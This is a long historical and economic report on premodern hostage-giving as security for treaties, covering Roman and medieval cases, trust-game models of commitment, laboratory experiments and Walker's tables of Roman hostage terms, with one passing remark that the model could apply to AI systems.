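# Hostages as collateral for agreements: premodern practice and the question of deals between AI systems

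## What a hostage was before modern times

In ancient and medieval diplomacy, a hostage was a person whom one party held to guarantee another's promise. Kings, cities and generals handed over hostages, often their own children, when they made peace, agreed a truce or promised money they could not pay at once. The hostages came home if the promise was kept, but if it was broken, the other side claimed the right to keep or harm them. The Latin word for a hostage is *obses* (plural *obsides*), and historians use "hostageship" for both the condition and the institution. In this report, the giver is the ruler or state that hands a hostage over, and the holder is the party that receives and keeps them.

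Today a hostage is usually someone seized without any agreement, whereas a premodern hostage was usually held under a treaty. The 1979 United Nations convention against hostage-taking describes the offender as someone who seizes or detains a person and threatens to kill, injure or go on detaining them in order to force a third party to act. *A haunting figure* (Herrmann and Palmieri, 2005), a long history of hostages, quotes this wording and contrasts it with the older custom. The Romans also held one person to make someone else behave. *The State of Play* (Bennett and Weikert, 2016) describes modern hostage situations as always crises, and medieval ones as often a long-term social contract.

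### Given or taken

According to Walker (1980), in *Hostages in Republican Rome*, the Latin *obses* properly meant someone handed over under an agreement between two parties, while the Greek *homeros* also covered people whom an enemy had captured. Latin authors tended to describe such captives as people "in the place of hostages". However, Thijs, in *Hostages of Rome*, found three passages where the historian Livy used *obses* for people detained without any agreement, and in all three Livy was working from a Greek source.

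Much recent work starts from the definition in Kosto's *Hostages in the Middle Ages* (2012), which treats a hostage as a kind of surety, a person whom one party deprives of liberty to guarantee what somebody else has undertaken to do. *The Hostages of the Northmen* (Olsson 2019), a study of Viking Age and medieval Scandinavia, spells out what follows from this. The hostage loses physical freedom, unlike a guarantor who only pledges to pay. The hostage is also a third party, not the person whose safety or release the two sides are bargaining over. The giver hands the hostage over, and both sides must acknowledge the person as a hostage for there to be any guarantee.

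A hostage could be "given" under duress. During Rome's war with Hannibal, rumours reached the Roman senate that the Italian city of Arretium was about to defect. A Roman commander marched a legion into the city and demanded hostages. When the local senators asked for two days to consider, he told them to produce the hostages at once, or he would take all of their children the next day. They gave in. Thijs still treats this as a recognised form of hostage-giving, because the demand was open to discussion and the senators could at first choose whom to send. Kaljusaar (2016), in *The Lives of Hostages and Their Influence on the Conversion and Acculturation*, makes the same distinction for the thirteenth-century Baltic, where crusaders extracted hostages from beaten enemies under duress but did not seize them. In such cases, the only remaining difference between giving and seizing hostages is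 that somebody has made a promise and knows who will answer for it.

Some historians question whether a person must have been given by agreement to count as a hostage. Gwen Seabourne argues that women were far more likely than men to be held in custody as a check on somebody's behaviour, and that very often their families had agreed to nothing, while formal written agreements were much more common for men (reported in Bachrach's 2017 review of a collection of essays on hostages). A definition that requires giving therefore leaves out many of the women. Parks (1996) had already extended the concept to some betrothals and political marriages, arguing that they detained women in the same way that ordinary hostage arrangements detained men. Bennett and Weikert doubt that any firm boundary fits the evidence, since medieval Europe had no legal definition of a hostage for most of the period and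 a person's status could change from year to year.

Kosto's definition is better for understanding how a promise is secured, because it requires a promise, but worse for counting the people who lost their freedom.

### Prisoners, captives, wards and brides

Several other kinds of people lived in the custody of a rival family or ruler and are easy to confuse with hostages. A prisoner of war was captured in the fighting and did not guarantee any promise. On Kaljusaar's account, the Baltic crusaders carried off prisoners as booty, and many of them probably ended up in slave markets, whereas hostages were handed over in the oath-taking ceremonies that accompanied surrender and baptism. A captive held for ransom was kept so that the captor could collect money for that person's own release. A hostage could be part of the same transaction, as the substitute whom a prisoner left behind in order to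 go home and raise the money.

Foster children and wards are harder to distinguish from hostages, because no one necessarily meant them harm. Noble families sent sons to grow up in other households to build alliances. William Marshal, later a famous English knight, served his apprenticeship with his relative the earl of Salisbury. Bennett and Weikert do not count him as a hostage because he went voluntarily, though his stay tied the two families together much as a hostage's might have. A ward was an heir or heiress, usually a child, in the custody of a lord who managed the inheritance and could profit from it. A treaty bride held two families to a peace by living among her former enemies, but her stay had no set end date.

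One person could occupy several of these positions. In 1209 William the Lion, king of Scots, handed his daughters Margaret and Isabella to King John of England under the Treaty of Norham. Some chroniclers called them hostages and others described them as wards awaiting marriage. Kosto counts them as hostages, but Seabourne is not sure. Both women eventually married English noblemen. Status could also change abruptly. In November 1449 the English defenders of the castle and palace at Rouen gave eight hostages to the French king as part of their surrender. When their commander, the duke of Somerset, failed to carry out the terms, the eight became prisoners of war. Bachrach explains that each man's fate then depended on his rank and on what his captors could get for him.

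### Why a promise needed a person

Suppose an army has surrounded a city, and the city offers to pay the besiegers a large sum over ten years if they leave now. Both sides would be better off with this deal. But once the army has gone, the city gains by not paying. The besiegers foresee this, so they stay, and the deal falls through. Political scientists and economists call this a commitment problem.

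Rulers could not enforce their agreements in court, as private people can, because no judge had the power to make a king comply. They did swear oaths, and treaties often called on the gods to punish whoever broke them. Walker grants that oaths had some force, but notes that even in early Rome expediency or anger sometimes overrode religion. Treaties also rarely covered every contingency, so each side could decide for itself, with considerable patriotic bias, whether anyone had broken the agreement.

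A hostage gave whoever made a promise something to lose, so the holder might trust the promise when an oath alone would not be enough. The Romans compared hostages to a *pignus*, the pledge that a borrower left with a lender, who returned it when the debt was paid and kept it if the borrower defaulted. In modern terms, the hostage was collateral, an idea economists have since turned into formal models.

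Hostages served purposes besides securing agreements, and Thijs doubts that security was always the main one. Hostages often failed to keep the peace, and the sources rarely mention severe punishment when givers broke their word, yet Rome kept collecting them. They may have served as evidence of good faith, or as a way to advertise a general's success. Quintus Minucius, who campaigned in northern Italy in the 190s BC, failed to get an official triumph (the victory parade through Rome) because he had no hostages to prove that his enemies had really surrendered. But Thijs also gives the best argument that hostages were more than symbols. Augustus demanded women from some peoples because he thought they made more effective hostages, and their sex should not have mattered if they were only symbols. Rome also tended to ask for more hostages when rebellions broke out, which makes sense only if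 more hostages meant more security.

### What hostages secured

Scholars used to disagree about whether the hostages given under a peace treaty secured the whole treaty or only the indemnity, the money that a defeated state owed the victor. Walker reviewed the cases where an ancient author states the purpose. A few concern money. The people of the Greek island of Samos, for instance, agreed to give hostages as security for an indemnity. More often, the hostages secured a complete set of terms or were meant to prevent renewed fighting. The indemnity theory did have some basis, since in Rome's treaty of 189 BC with the Aetolians, a league of Greek communities, the period of the hostages' detention closely matched the period of the payments.

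Hostages could also secure promises that lasted only an afternoon. A general who agreed to meet a weaker opponent for talks could demand hostages as a condition and release them afterward. Commanders also asked for hostages from mercenaries, and from traitors who offered to open a gate, in case the offer was a trap. After the murder of Julius Caesar in 44 BC, his allies Antony and Lepidus gave their sons as hostages to guarantee the assassins' safety. The University of St Andrews' *Eadgifu, Louis IV, and Female Power* (2019) describes medieval rulers giving hostages to obtain the release of captives and to guarantee safe passage, for example for people leaving a besieged town or crossing hostile country.

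A promise of loyalty after a conquest was much more open-ended. In 1220 the master of a German crusading order offered defeated Estonian elders perpetual peace if they would accept baptism and hand over their sons. Kaljusaar counts at least 40 known occasions in the thirteenth century when the Catholic conquerors of Livonia and Prussia, on the eastern Baltic coast, demanded hostages from local elites. The conquerors did not trust their new subjects and had few other ways to enforce a surrender.

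### One side or both

In the Baltic cases, only one side gave hostages. This was usual after a defeat, and such cases are by far the largest group among the ancient incidents Walker collected. A side that gave hostages on these terms was admitting its inferiority, and Greek authors could use "hostageship" as the opposite of "sovereignty". Rome normally took hostages from enemies who surrendered to it, while Roman law made it a capital crime to hand a citizen over to an enemy.

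When only the loser gives hostages, nothing secures the winner's promise. In the second century BC the Syrian general Tryphon captured the Jewish leader Jonathan Maccabaeus and agreed to release him in return for hostages. Tryphon received two of Jonathan's children and killed Jonathan anyway.

Parties of roughly equal strength could deal with this by exchanging hostages. Rome's Italian allies did so in 91 BC, when their cities were secretly forming a league against Rome. Each city had reason to fear that another would lose its nerve and make a separate peace, so they sent hostages to one another as a guarantee. A Roman magistrate named Servilius learned of the exchange at the town of Asculum and intervened, and the violence that followed set off the Social War between Rome and its allies. Exchanges were hard to hide, which was a drawback for conspirators. In 52 BC the Carnutes, a people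 of Gaul, did without hostages to avoid revealing their planned revolt against Caesar.

The fullest surviving description of an exchange concerns Perseus, king of Macedon, and Genthius, king of Illyria, who allied against Rome in 168 BC. Perseus first accepted the draft terms. Genthius then swore his oath and sent his hostages with an envoy. Perseus swore in turn, accepted the Illyrians and sent Macedonian hostages to Genthius. He released the money he had promised only after that. Walker thinks other exchanges probably followed a similar order, and found no surviving evidence that Rome ever took part in one as an equal. Olsson considers exchanges far more common in medieval Europe, where they typically covered a temporary ceasefire, after which the hostages went home. They may have been more common there because no single power dominated as Rome had.

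### From Rome to 1748

The custom is older than Rome. High-ranking hostages guaranteed the loyalty of ancient Egypt's vassal kingdoms, and the future Philip II of Macedon was a hostage in Thebes. Rome took most of its hostages through formal surrender, but from the end of its second war with Carthage in 201 BC it also required them in peace treaties with states outside Italy. As the western empire weakened, Rome gave hostages too. Aetius, later a leading Roman general, spent part of his youth as a hostage of the Visigoths and then of the Huns. Lavelle's *Perceiving and Personifying Status and Submission in Pre-Viking England* repeats Kosto's observation of a similar reversal among the Franks, who took hostages from their neighbours until about 840 and afterwards gave hostages to Vikings.

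From the eleventh century hostages had more uses, and women appear among them more often. The practice survived the spread of written law and finance. When the English barons imposed Magna Carta on King John in 1215, they relied on a written charter and a council of twenty-five barons instead of asking him for hostages, though he had demanded hostages from them on a menacing scale. John went back on the charter, and rulers kept giving hostages for centuries. Under the Treaty of Aix-la-Chapelle in 1748, English noblemen still went to live in Paris, on their word of honour, until France got back some of its North American possessions. Herrmann and Palmieri place the decline of the practice soon afterwards.

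### What the records miss

Nearly all of the evidence comes from people writing about other things. A chronicler, for example, mentions in passing that a defeated duke gave hostages. Bennett and Weikert point out that one such mention may be the only direct evidence for a particular hostage, and that the captives historians know well, such as Richard the Lionheart, are well known because they were unusual. For England before the ninth century, Lavelle can find only four references to hostages, apart from some place names. One is a carving on a small box, and another is a letter in which a bishop figuratively calls himself a sort of hostage of peace.

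The writers were also biased. Caesar is the main source on the Gauls he fought, and Walker warns that the stories of Rome's kindness to its hostages come from markedly pro-Roman authors. The Icelandic and Norwegian sagas were mostly written down in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, long after the Viking events they describe, and the sagas about kings tend to favour the Norwegian crown. Even good records can mislead, because King John's government left far more paperwork than earlier reigns, which makes his hostages much easier to trace than those of his predecessors. Female hostages are particularly hard to identify, because early medieval texts call very few women hostages. Scribes may have hesitated to apply the word to women of high rank.

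All of this makes it hard to say how often taking hostages worked. Chroniclers had more to write about when one side revolted than when both kept a truce, so the surviving cases probably exaggerate how often agreements failed. The sources may also understate how often hostages were punished, because ancient authors often lose interest in them once the fighting resumes. Even Thijs, who thinks Rome seldom punished hostages severely, acknowledges that it may have executed more than the texts record.

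## How a hostage makes a promise believable

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling considers a kidnapper who wants to release a prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise to say nothing, but the promise is worthless because nothing will hold the prisoner to it after the release. Schelling's solution is for the prisoner to confess to something that invites blackmail or, if there is nothing to confess, to commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper can then release the prisoner, because each can ruin the other.

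Oddly, the captive gives the hostage here and the kidnapper holds it. The guilty secret serves the purpose that a king's son served in a medieval treaty.

Schelling argues more broadly that a person whom nobody can hurt cannot make a believable promise. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a company's legal privileges, and it is useful because a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money. He mentions narcotics rings that reportedly employed only addicts, and gangs that met in public places where neither side could have massacred the other and escaped. He thought the old institution of hostages deserved the attention of game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

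### The trust game

The sociologist Werner Raub (2009) works out the logic in *Commitments by Hostage Posting* with a model called the trust game, in which two players move one after the other. In the example of the army and the besieged city, the army moves first and decides whether to leave. If it stays, both sides do poorly, and the city gets a payoff that Raub labels P. If it leaves, the city chooses between paying what it promised, which gives it R, and keeping the money, which gives it T. The city prefers T to R and R to P. The army does best if it leaves and is paid, worse if it stays, and worst if it leaves and is not paid.

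Suppose P is 4, R is 10 and T is 16. Game theorists solve such a game backward, from the last move to the first. Once the army has gone, the city can get 16 by cheating or 10 by paying, so it cheats. The army foresees this and stays. The city ends up with 4, although it would have preferred to pay and get 10.

Raub then adds a move at the start, in which the city may hand over a hostage. In the simplest version the city loses the hostage only if it gave one, the army left and the city then cheated. Call the value of the hostage to the city K. A city that cheats now gets T − K, and a city that pays still gets R. Paying is better if

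K > T − R.

With these numbers, T − R is 6, so the hostage must be worth more than 6 to the city. If K is 7, cheating yields 9 and paying yields 10, and the army can safely leave. If K is 5, cheating yields 11, so the city still does better by cheating.

When K is large enough, the city gives the hostage, the army leaves, the city pays and the hostage comes home. The city ends up with 10 instead of 4, so it has a reason to offer the hostage even if no one forces it to. Raub's main interest in the model is when selfish people will bind themselves voluntarily.

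How precious a hostage must be depends on the gain from cheating, not on the size of the deal. A major alliance might need only a modest hostage if neither ally would gain much by leaving, while a three-day truce might need a very precious one if a surprise attack during the truce would win the war.

### Judging what a hostage is worth

K is the value the giver puts on the hostage, which the holder cannot observe directly. Schelling calls this the main drawback of exchanging hostages. A king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to convince the enemy that he does not secretly dislike her.

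In *The Hostage Problem*, the economist David Friedman retells a famous English case from a biography of William Marshal written soon after Marshal's death. During the twelfth-century civil war between King Stephen and Matilda, who both claimed the crown, William's father John was holding Newbury Castle for Matilda. He promised Stephen that he would surrender unless a relieving army came within three days, and he gave William as a hostage. He then used the time to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he still had William's brother, and the hammer and anvil to make more sons.

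Friedman thinks Stephen overestimated K. That is probably right, but John's answer is poor evidence for it. Even a father who loved his son desperately would have had reason to sound indifferent, since the threat was only useful to Stephen if John cared. John's actions are better evidence, but they could mean either that he valued William little or that he guessed Stephen would not go through with it.

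A holder can also misjudge T − R. In a Norse myth that Friedman discusses, the wolf Fenrir lets the gods bind him only if they guarantee to free him should he fail to break the fetter. The guarantee is the god Tyr's right hand. Fenrir fails, the gods leave him bound, and Tyr loses his hand. The gods valued the hand, but they valued a bound wolf more. Breaking the promise may also have been easier because all of them benefited while only Tyr lost a hand.

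### When the holder might not act

Raub's simple model takes it for granted that a giver who cheats loses the hostage. The next step drops that assumption and is an extension of his model, not part of it. Let p be the chance, as the giver sees it, that the holder will act after a breach. A giver who cheats then expects to lose pK on average instead of K, and the hostage binds only if

pK > T − R.

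If p is 0.3 and T − R is still 6, the hostage must be worth more than 20. The required value rises quickly as the holder becomes less believable.

| Chance that the holder acts (p) | The hostage must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 60 |

This assumes that the giver treats a 30 percent chance of losing something worth 20 exactly like a certain loss of 6. The expected loss needed to keep the giver to the promise would be smaller for a cautious giver and larger for a gambler. The giver doesn't have to be a ruler or even a human being for the inequality to hold, so it could also apply to an AI system.

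There is good reason to expect p to be low. Once the giver has cheated, harming the hostage cannot undo the breach. The holder would lose whatever the living hostage was still worth, and might feel guilty. Stephen had nothing to gain by killing William, whom he had come to like, and spared him. A shrewd giver foresees this before signing. One set of study notes on the economist Oliver Williamson's article about hostages rejects the whole argument on this ground, because holders will execute or return hostages only if doing so benefits them at that moment.

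The objection is sound if the holder has no later bargains to consider. But a holder who expects to take more hostages from other people has a reason to carry out the threat now, because leniency would make the threat less believable in every later bargain. Friedman adds that John might not have dared to cheat Stephen if Stephen had been the sort of man who would kill the boy even when it served no purpose. Schelling also recommends dividing a large threat into a series of small ones, so that carrying out the first makes the others believable. A holder could do this with twenty hostages but not with one.

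The holder can also choose a punishment that is easier to carry out, such as refusing to send the hostage home. Suppose the giver would count a son's death as a loss of 40 but thinks there is only a 0.1 chance that the holder would kill him. The expected loss is 4, which is too small to outweigh a temptation of 6 to break the promise. If the giver instead counts the son's long detention as a loss of 15 and puts its chance at 0.8, the expected loss is 12, and the promise holds. This invented example shows how hostages could secure agreements even if holders seldom killed them, as Thijs believes was true of Rome.

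### Compensating and signalling

So far the hostage has worked only by making cheating less attractive, which Raub calls binding. He describes two other ways a hostage can make someone willing to trust. They are easiest to see in his example from the job market. An employer spends a lot on training a new employee, who may then leave for a better offer. The employee could sign a contract to repay part of the cost if they leave early. They could also buy a house near the job, so that leaving would mean moving again.

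The contract binds the employee and also compensates the employer, who gets some money back if things go badly. The need for compensation depends on how likely things are to go wrong without any cheating. An employee may fall ill, or a city may be unable to pay after a failed harvest. In Raub's fuller model, if such misfortunes are likely, the hostage must be worth something to the holder, or trusting even an honest partner is not worthwhile. If they are rare, the hostage only needs to bind the partner. Premodern holders sometimes had this kind of compensation, since captors like those at Rouen could hope to profit from their hostages after a breach.

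The employer has no use for the house, so it cannot serve as compensation, but it can serve as a signal. The employer does not know whether the employee expects offers from elsewhere, but the employee does. An employee who expects them will be reluctant to buy a house, because settling down weakens his position when he bargains with a new employer. Buying one is therefore evidence that he plans to stay. *Hostage Posting as a Mechanism of Trust* (Raub, 2004) combines binding, compensation and signalling in one model with two kinds of partner, one who could cheat and one who could not. The hostage distinguishes them only if posting it costs the reliable partner less than the unreliable one.

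By the same reasoning, a ruler who hesitated to send an heir might have been planning to fight again in the spring. But if a treacherous ruler finds it as easy to send a child as an honest one does, the holder learns nothing about the ruler's plans from the child's arrival. Signalling also fails when the giver could not have refused. A defeated town that hands over its sons under threat of destruction shows little beyond its fear. Most of the ancient cases that Walker collected came after defeats, so binding probably mattered more than signalling in premodern practice.

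### When the holder will not give the hostage back

The more a hostage is worth to its holder as compensation, the more he is tempted to keep it, whether or not the giver has behaved. In Friedman's example, a buyer orders a hundred bushels of rice for delivery in a month, and the seller asks for a deposit in case the buyer backs out. The seller can then gain by breaking the contract if he keeps the deposit and sells the rice to someone else. If the seller leaves a deposit instead, the buyer has the same temptation. Friedman's solution is for the buyer to leave his eldest son. The son means a great deal to his father but is of no use to the seller, so the seller has no reason to keep him.

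Raub credits Williamson (1983) with distinguishing what a hostage is worth to the party who gives it from what it is worth to the party who receives it. *Credible Commitments* made this distinction central to the economic theory of hostages. Williamson wrote about companies, which often have to make specialised investments that would be worth little outside one business relationship. The holder may simply keep the hostage, a danger he calls the expropriation hazard. His answer is to choose a hostage that is valuable to the giver and of little use to the holder.

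Another extension of the simple model shows why the hazard matters so much. Let q be the chance that the giver keeps the promise and loses the hostage anyway, through the holder's greed or through bad luck. An honest giver now expects R − qK and a cheat expects T − pK, so the hostage binds only if

(p − q)K > T − R.

A hostage works only if the giver is more likely to lose it by cheating than by keeping faith, so it fails if the holder keeps hostages regardless. The hostage's value, K, also has an upper limit. A giver who could lose a very precious hostage through no fault of its own may do better without a deal, and will refuse unless R − qK is greater than P. With P = 4, R = 10, T = 16 and p = 0.3, as before, and q = 0.1, the hostage must be worth more than 30 and less than 60. If q rises to 0.15, both limits become 40 and no hostage will work. Raub's fuller model also has an upper limit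 on K when a faithful giver can lose the hostage. He considers this an improvement because in the simple model people would willingly hand over hostages of unlimited value, which they do not do in reality.

Williamson's answer lowers q without lowering K. It may even raise p, because a holder loses less by punishing a hostage who is of no use to him. But the holder gives up compensation, since a son whom he cannot ransom, marry off or put to work will not repay a lost indemnity. It is therefore not obvious that holders should always have preferred the hostage with no other use. One who could fetch a ransom was better insurance against a giver who was honest but poor.

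### Hostages on both sides

In the simple trust game only one player can cheat, but both sides of a treaty usually could, as Tryphon's treatment of Jonathan Maccabaeus showed. Raub and Williamson both discuss mutual exchange for such cases, in which each side gives a hostage worth more to it than it would gain by cheating. The exchange also protects the hostages, because a side that mistreats the one it holds can expect the same treatment for the one it gave.

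Criminals have used hostages as collateral in recent times, since they cannot take their contracts to court either. Giacomo Lauro, a former member of the Calabrian mafia who became a state witness, testified in 1992 that Colombian cocaine suppliers used to send family members to Europe as a guarantee, and that the Calabrians sent hostages to Colombia in return.

Schelling considered an exchange of children between the United States and the Soviet Union. He saw not the slightest chance that America would start a nuclear war in Russia if every American five-year-old spent a year at kindergarten there, with each new class arriving before the old one left. He doubted that Americans could ever be equally sure that Russian children in America would restrain the Russian government. He also noticed that the children did not have to move, because two countries that leave their cities undefended against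 each other's missiles have in effect exchanged their whole populations as hostages. Looking back in 1993 in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he named the exchange of hostages among the ancient forerunners of deterrence.

However, the mutual protection of hostages has a drawback that the simple formula omits. If one side breaks the agreement, the other may not dare to punish the hostage it holds, because the side that cheated still holds its child. This lowers p. Whether an exchange is stronger than a hostage from one side depends on whether an abusive holder or a timid one is the greater danger.

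### Laboratory tests

Researchers have tested these ideas mostly with students, using small sums of money as the hostage. Raub and Gideon Keren ran some of the early experiments, published in *Hostages as a commitment device* (1993) and *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting* (Keren and Raub 1993). The latter used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Reviewing these and other experiments, Raub concludes that hostages had a strong effect on trust and cooperation when they compensated the player who had trusted.

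*Efficiency in the trust game* (Bracht and Feltovich, 2007) is the most direct test of the formula. The experiment had 15 sessions with 288 participants, mainly undergraduates in London and Exeter. An investor had 2 points and could keep or invest them. An investment grew to 8 points and passed to another player, the allocator, who could split it evenly or keep everything, so cheating gained the allocator 4 points. After five rounds of this, most groups played ten more in which the allocator first put down a deposit. An allocator who kept all 8 points lost the deposit, which did not go to the investor. The deposit could be 0 or 3 points in some groups and 0, 3 or 6 in others. In some groups the allocator chose the amount, and in others a computer set it. Two rounds counted for payment, at £1 a point, and participants earned about £10 on average, including £5 for turning up.

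By the formula, a deposit of 6 should work and a deposit of 3 should be useless.

| Deposit | Investors who invested | Allocators who then split |
|---|---|---|
| None possible | 40% | 41% |
| 3, the most allowed, chosen | 59% | 39% |
| 3, the most allowed, imposed | 59% | 43% |
| 6, chosen | 92% | 97% |
| 6, imposed | 100% | 95% |

The large deposit worked almost exactly as the theory predicts. Allocators who could choose it did so in 76 percent of rounds. It worked just as well when the computer imposed it, which suggests that a hostage can bind its giver without the giver's goodwill. This matters for premodern practice because many hostages were surrendered under duress. The investor never received the deposit, so the hostage worked here without compensating the investor.

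Investors treated the small deposit of 3 points as a sign of good intentions and invested more often than they did with no deposit. But allocators who made this deposit were no more honest than those in the groups without deposits, and investors who trusted them got back about 1.6 points on average for the 2 they invested. Investors learned this slowly, investing less and less over the ten rounds. By the last round, the allocators who had chosen their own deposits had stopped splitting entirely. Holders who accept a hostage worth less than the gain from breaking the promise may be worse off than holders who ask for none.

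Bracht and Feltovich also looked for what economists call crowding out, in which a weak penalty makes people behave less decently than they would with no penalty, but found only limited evidence of it. They describe an earlier experiment by Houser and colleagues in which strong threats got investors the return they had asked for, while weak threats often got them nothing.

In *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019) tested a situation closer to that of Schelling's kidnapper. They had 186 students at the University of Bologna play a game about a joint venture. If either player stayed out, both got €4.50. If both went in, a coin toss decided who controlled the proceeds. That player could share, giving each €6.50, or take €8.50 and leave the other with a loss of €1. After eight rounds, the researchers labelled the 94 students who had chosen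 to cheat three times or more "hawks" and the rest "doves", with the hawk label serving as the guilty secret. In some later rounds, a player who knew the other was a hawk could pay €0.50 to fine the hawk €4.

Cheating gained €2, so a fine of €4 would deter a hawk who thought the chance of being fined was better than one half. Hawks did cooperate more with one another when fines were possible. Pairs of hawks who had both chosen to reveal their label cooperated about as often as pairs of doves. But few hawks were willing to give this hostage, and the share who revealed their label fell when the fine became available, although mutual vulnerability was their best route to cooperation. Those who did reveal it may have been unusually good at understanding the game, so their success is weak evidence about everyone else.

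The experiment also bears on whether holders will carry out their threats. Gambetta and Przepiorka show that a purely selfish player would never spend €0.50 on a fine, since by then the round is over and the money is gone. The hawks who cooperated must have expected one another to punish for some other reason, perhaps spite. Secrets have one advantage over people as hostages, because a holder who reveals a crime leaves the punishment to the police and bears little of the burden.

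In *Fostering cooperation through the enhancement of own vulnerability* (Kopányi-Peuker, Offerman and Sloof, 2017), players in a Prisoner's Dilemma could raise the damage that the other player's punishment would do to them. Players learned to cooperate only when they had this option. This held whether they raised their vulnerability in one leap or in small steps that each depended on what the other player did.

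### What money leaves out

These experiments are good evidence that a large enough penalty makes people trustworthy and that others notice. They are much weaker evidence about treaties, because the designs remove most of what made human hostages difficult. In Bracht and Feltovich's sessions, a computer took the deposit from every player who cheated (p = 1) and never from an honest one (q = 0), and everyone knew what the deposit was worth. Stephen knew none of these things about William Marshal, and John had to guess what Stephen would do.

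No participant had to hurt anybody either. Paying 50 cents to fine a stranger is a small decision, and it is hard to say what it implies about a king who must order the death of a child he knows. Pity would make hostage holders milder than the students, while anger, honour and being watched by an army might make them harsher. Someone who keeps a promise to save £6 may also reason differently when a son and a kingdom are at stake.

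Unlike money, a hostage also has interests of his own. The formula counts the giver's loss and, in fuller versions, the holder's gain, but not the hostage's loss. A son whose father values him at 5 and a son whose father values him at 7 may suffer equally in captivity, but the formula distinguishes them only by whether the treaty holds. A hostage can also run away, make friends with the holder or fall ill, which a deposit cannot. Gambetta and Przepiorka point out that a family can offer far fewer prized relatives than secrets, and that a person who gives a secret bears the risk personally instead of passing it to a relative. A human hostage has one advantage over a secret, because the holder can't keep a copy after sending him home.

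## Who was given, how many and for how long

A holder could specify which families the hostages came from, how many there were, their ages and how long they would stay. He could not measure how much a king loved his son, so he had to hope that the giver valued the hostages more than what he would gain by breaking the agreement. Rome set such terms in three peace treaties within thirteen years, and enough of the terms survive to compare them.

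### Three Roman treaties

Carthage gave hostages to Rome in 201 BC, the Aetolian League in 189 BC, and Antiochus III, who ruled Syria and much of western Asia, in 188 BC. Walker compares the terms in *The System of Hostage Regulations in Rome and the Greco-Roman World*, relying mostly on the historian Polybius, who lived close to the events.

| | Carthage, 201 BC | Aetolian League, 189 BC | Antiochus III, 188 BC |
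|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Age | 14 to 30 | 12 to 40 | 18 to 40 |
| Length of service | No term recorded | Six years | Three years each |
| Exempt from selection | Nobody recorded | Three serving officials, and anyone who had already been a hostage in Rome | Nobody recorded |
| Replacement | Disputed | Only for hostages who died | Every three years, except for the king's son |

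The Aetolian terms are the most detailed. The Romans chose the hostages, but they could not take the League's general, cavalry commander or public secretary. Walker thinks many treaties had such a limit, because a state could hardly function while a foreign power held its officials. King Demetrius Poliorcetes of Macedon had accepted a similar limit in 304 BC, when he took a hundred citizens of Rhodes as hostages but no officeholders.

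Antiochus had to replace his hostages every three years, except for his younger son, also called Antiochus. Appian records this exception in *The Syrian Wars*, and Walker notes that the Roman Senate added the whole clause when it ratified the treaty. One Syrian nobleman could stand in for another, but only the heir to the throne would have been as good a hostage as the king's younger son. Rotation spared the noble families a long separation while barely weakening Rome's hold on the king.

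Carthage's hostages are the hardest to count. In Appian's *Punic Wars*, the Roman general Scipio demands 150 children, to be chosen by him, as security for an armistice, whereas Polybius reports 100 hostages for the peace itself. Some historians infer that there were two groups. Walker doubts this, because Rome had little reason to send home the hostages who had just secured the armistice and then collect others for the peace.

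It is also unclear how long Carthage had to supply hostages. It owed Rome fifty yearly payments, and some of its hostages were still in Italy in 168 BC. In *The Termination of Hostageship*, Walker argues that Rome sent the last of them home in 152 or 151 BC, when the payments ended. Her best evidence is that Rome demanded 300 new hostages in 149 BC, which makes little sense if it still had the old ones. But Rome did not always keep hostages until the payments ended. It released four of Sparta's five around 190 BC, several years before Sparta's last payment was due.

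People who gave hostages cared whether the agreement stated how long the hostages would be held. Appian writes that when the Carthaginians surrendered their children "without any fixed conditions" in 149 BC, some tore out their hair on the shore, and the Carthaginians felt that they were really giving up the city, which Rome later destroyed.

A truce needed a rule for what happened to the hostages if the peace talks failed. In 197 BC Philip V of Macedon bought a four-month truce with two hundred talents of silver and a group of hostages that included his son Demetrius. Rome was to return the money and the hostages if it rejected the peace. Walker considers this the sensible arrangement, because once the two sides were back at war they would have no chance to discuss the hostages. In Appian's account, Scipio offers Carthage the reverse, promising to release the hostages once Rome ratifies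 the treaty. Täubler proposed that a "not" had dropped out of the Greek text, a solution that Walker favours but most scholars have not accepted.

### Men, women and children

In her *Conclusion*, Walker counts 218 historical occasions on which one side obtained hostages from another. She could establish the hostages' sex in 84 cases and their age group in 101.

| | Greek holders | Roman holders | Other holders | Total |
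|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sex** | | | | |
| Male | 36 | 28 | 5 | 69 |
| Female or mixed | 8 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| All cases | 44 | 31 | 9 | 84 |
| **Age** | | | | |
| Adults | 21 | 18 | 3 | 42 |
| Children | 15 | 24 | 4 | 43 |
| Mixed | 6 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| All cases | 42 | 46 | 13 | 101 |

Walker uses "child" for anyone who depended on somebody else's authority and had no standing of their own, and she warns that some of these children may have been forty years old. Many of the cases therefore concern grown sons of powerful men. She counted hostages as male only where the wording left no real doubt, since a Greek or Latin author could use a masculine word for a group of men and women. The table omits many people whose sex nobody recorded.

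The Romans took children as hostages in about half of the cases and the Greeks in about a third. The gap is much wider in formal treaties, where a holder was freest to ask for what he wanted. Romans took children in 17 of their 22 treaty cases and Greeks in 7 of 19. Outside treaties, circumstances often decided who was taken. An army in the field, for example, had no children with it, so its opponent had to accept soldiers. In 10 of the 18 Roman cases with adult hostages, the Romans had seized or detained them without an agreement.

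Greek attitudes to female hostages changed quickly. In 361 BC a rebel named Rheomithras gave his wife and children to the king of Egypt as security for his loyalty, and the Athenian writer Xenophon cited him as an example of wickedness. In 303 BC the Spartan Cleonymus took two hundred women and girls from Metapontum, a Greek city in southern Italy, and one ancient author attributed this to lust. By the second century BC, Polybius criticised the Carthaginians for failing to hold on to the wives and children of their mercenaries. Walker concludes that taking women had become normal Greek practice, though Roman practice did not follow.

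### Few from a king, many from a council

Walker's list of hostage numbers has 43 entries, of which 13 are for Greek holders, 26 for Roman holders and 4 for others. The numbers range from two hostages, whom Antony took from the king of Commagene in 38 BC, to seven hundred, whom the future emperor Augustus took from the Dalmatians a few years later. Most fall between 20 and 600.

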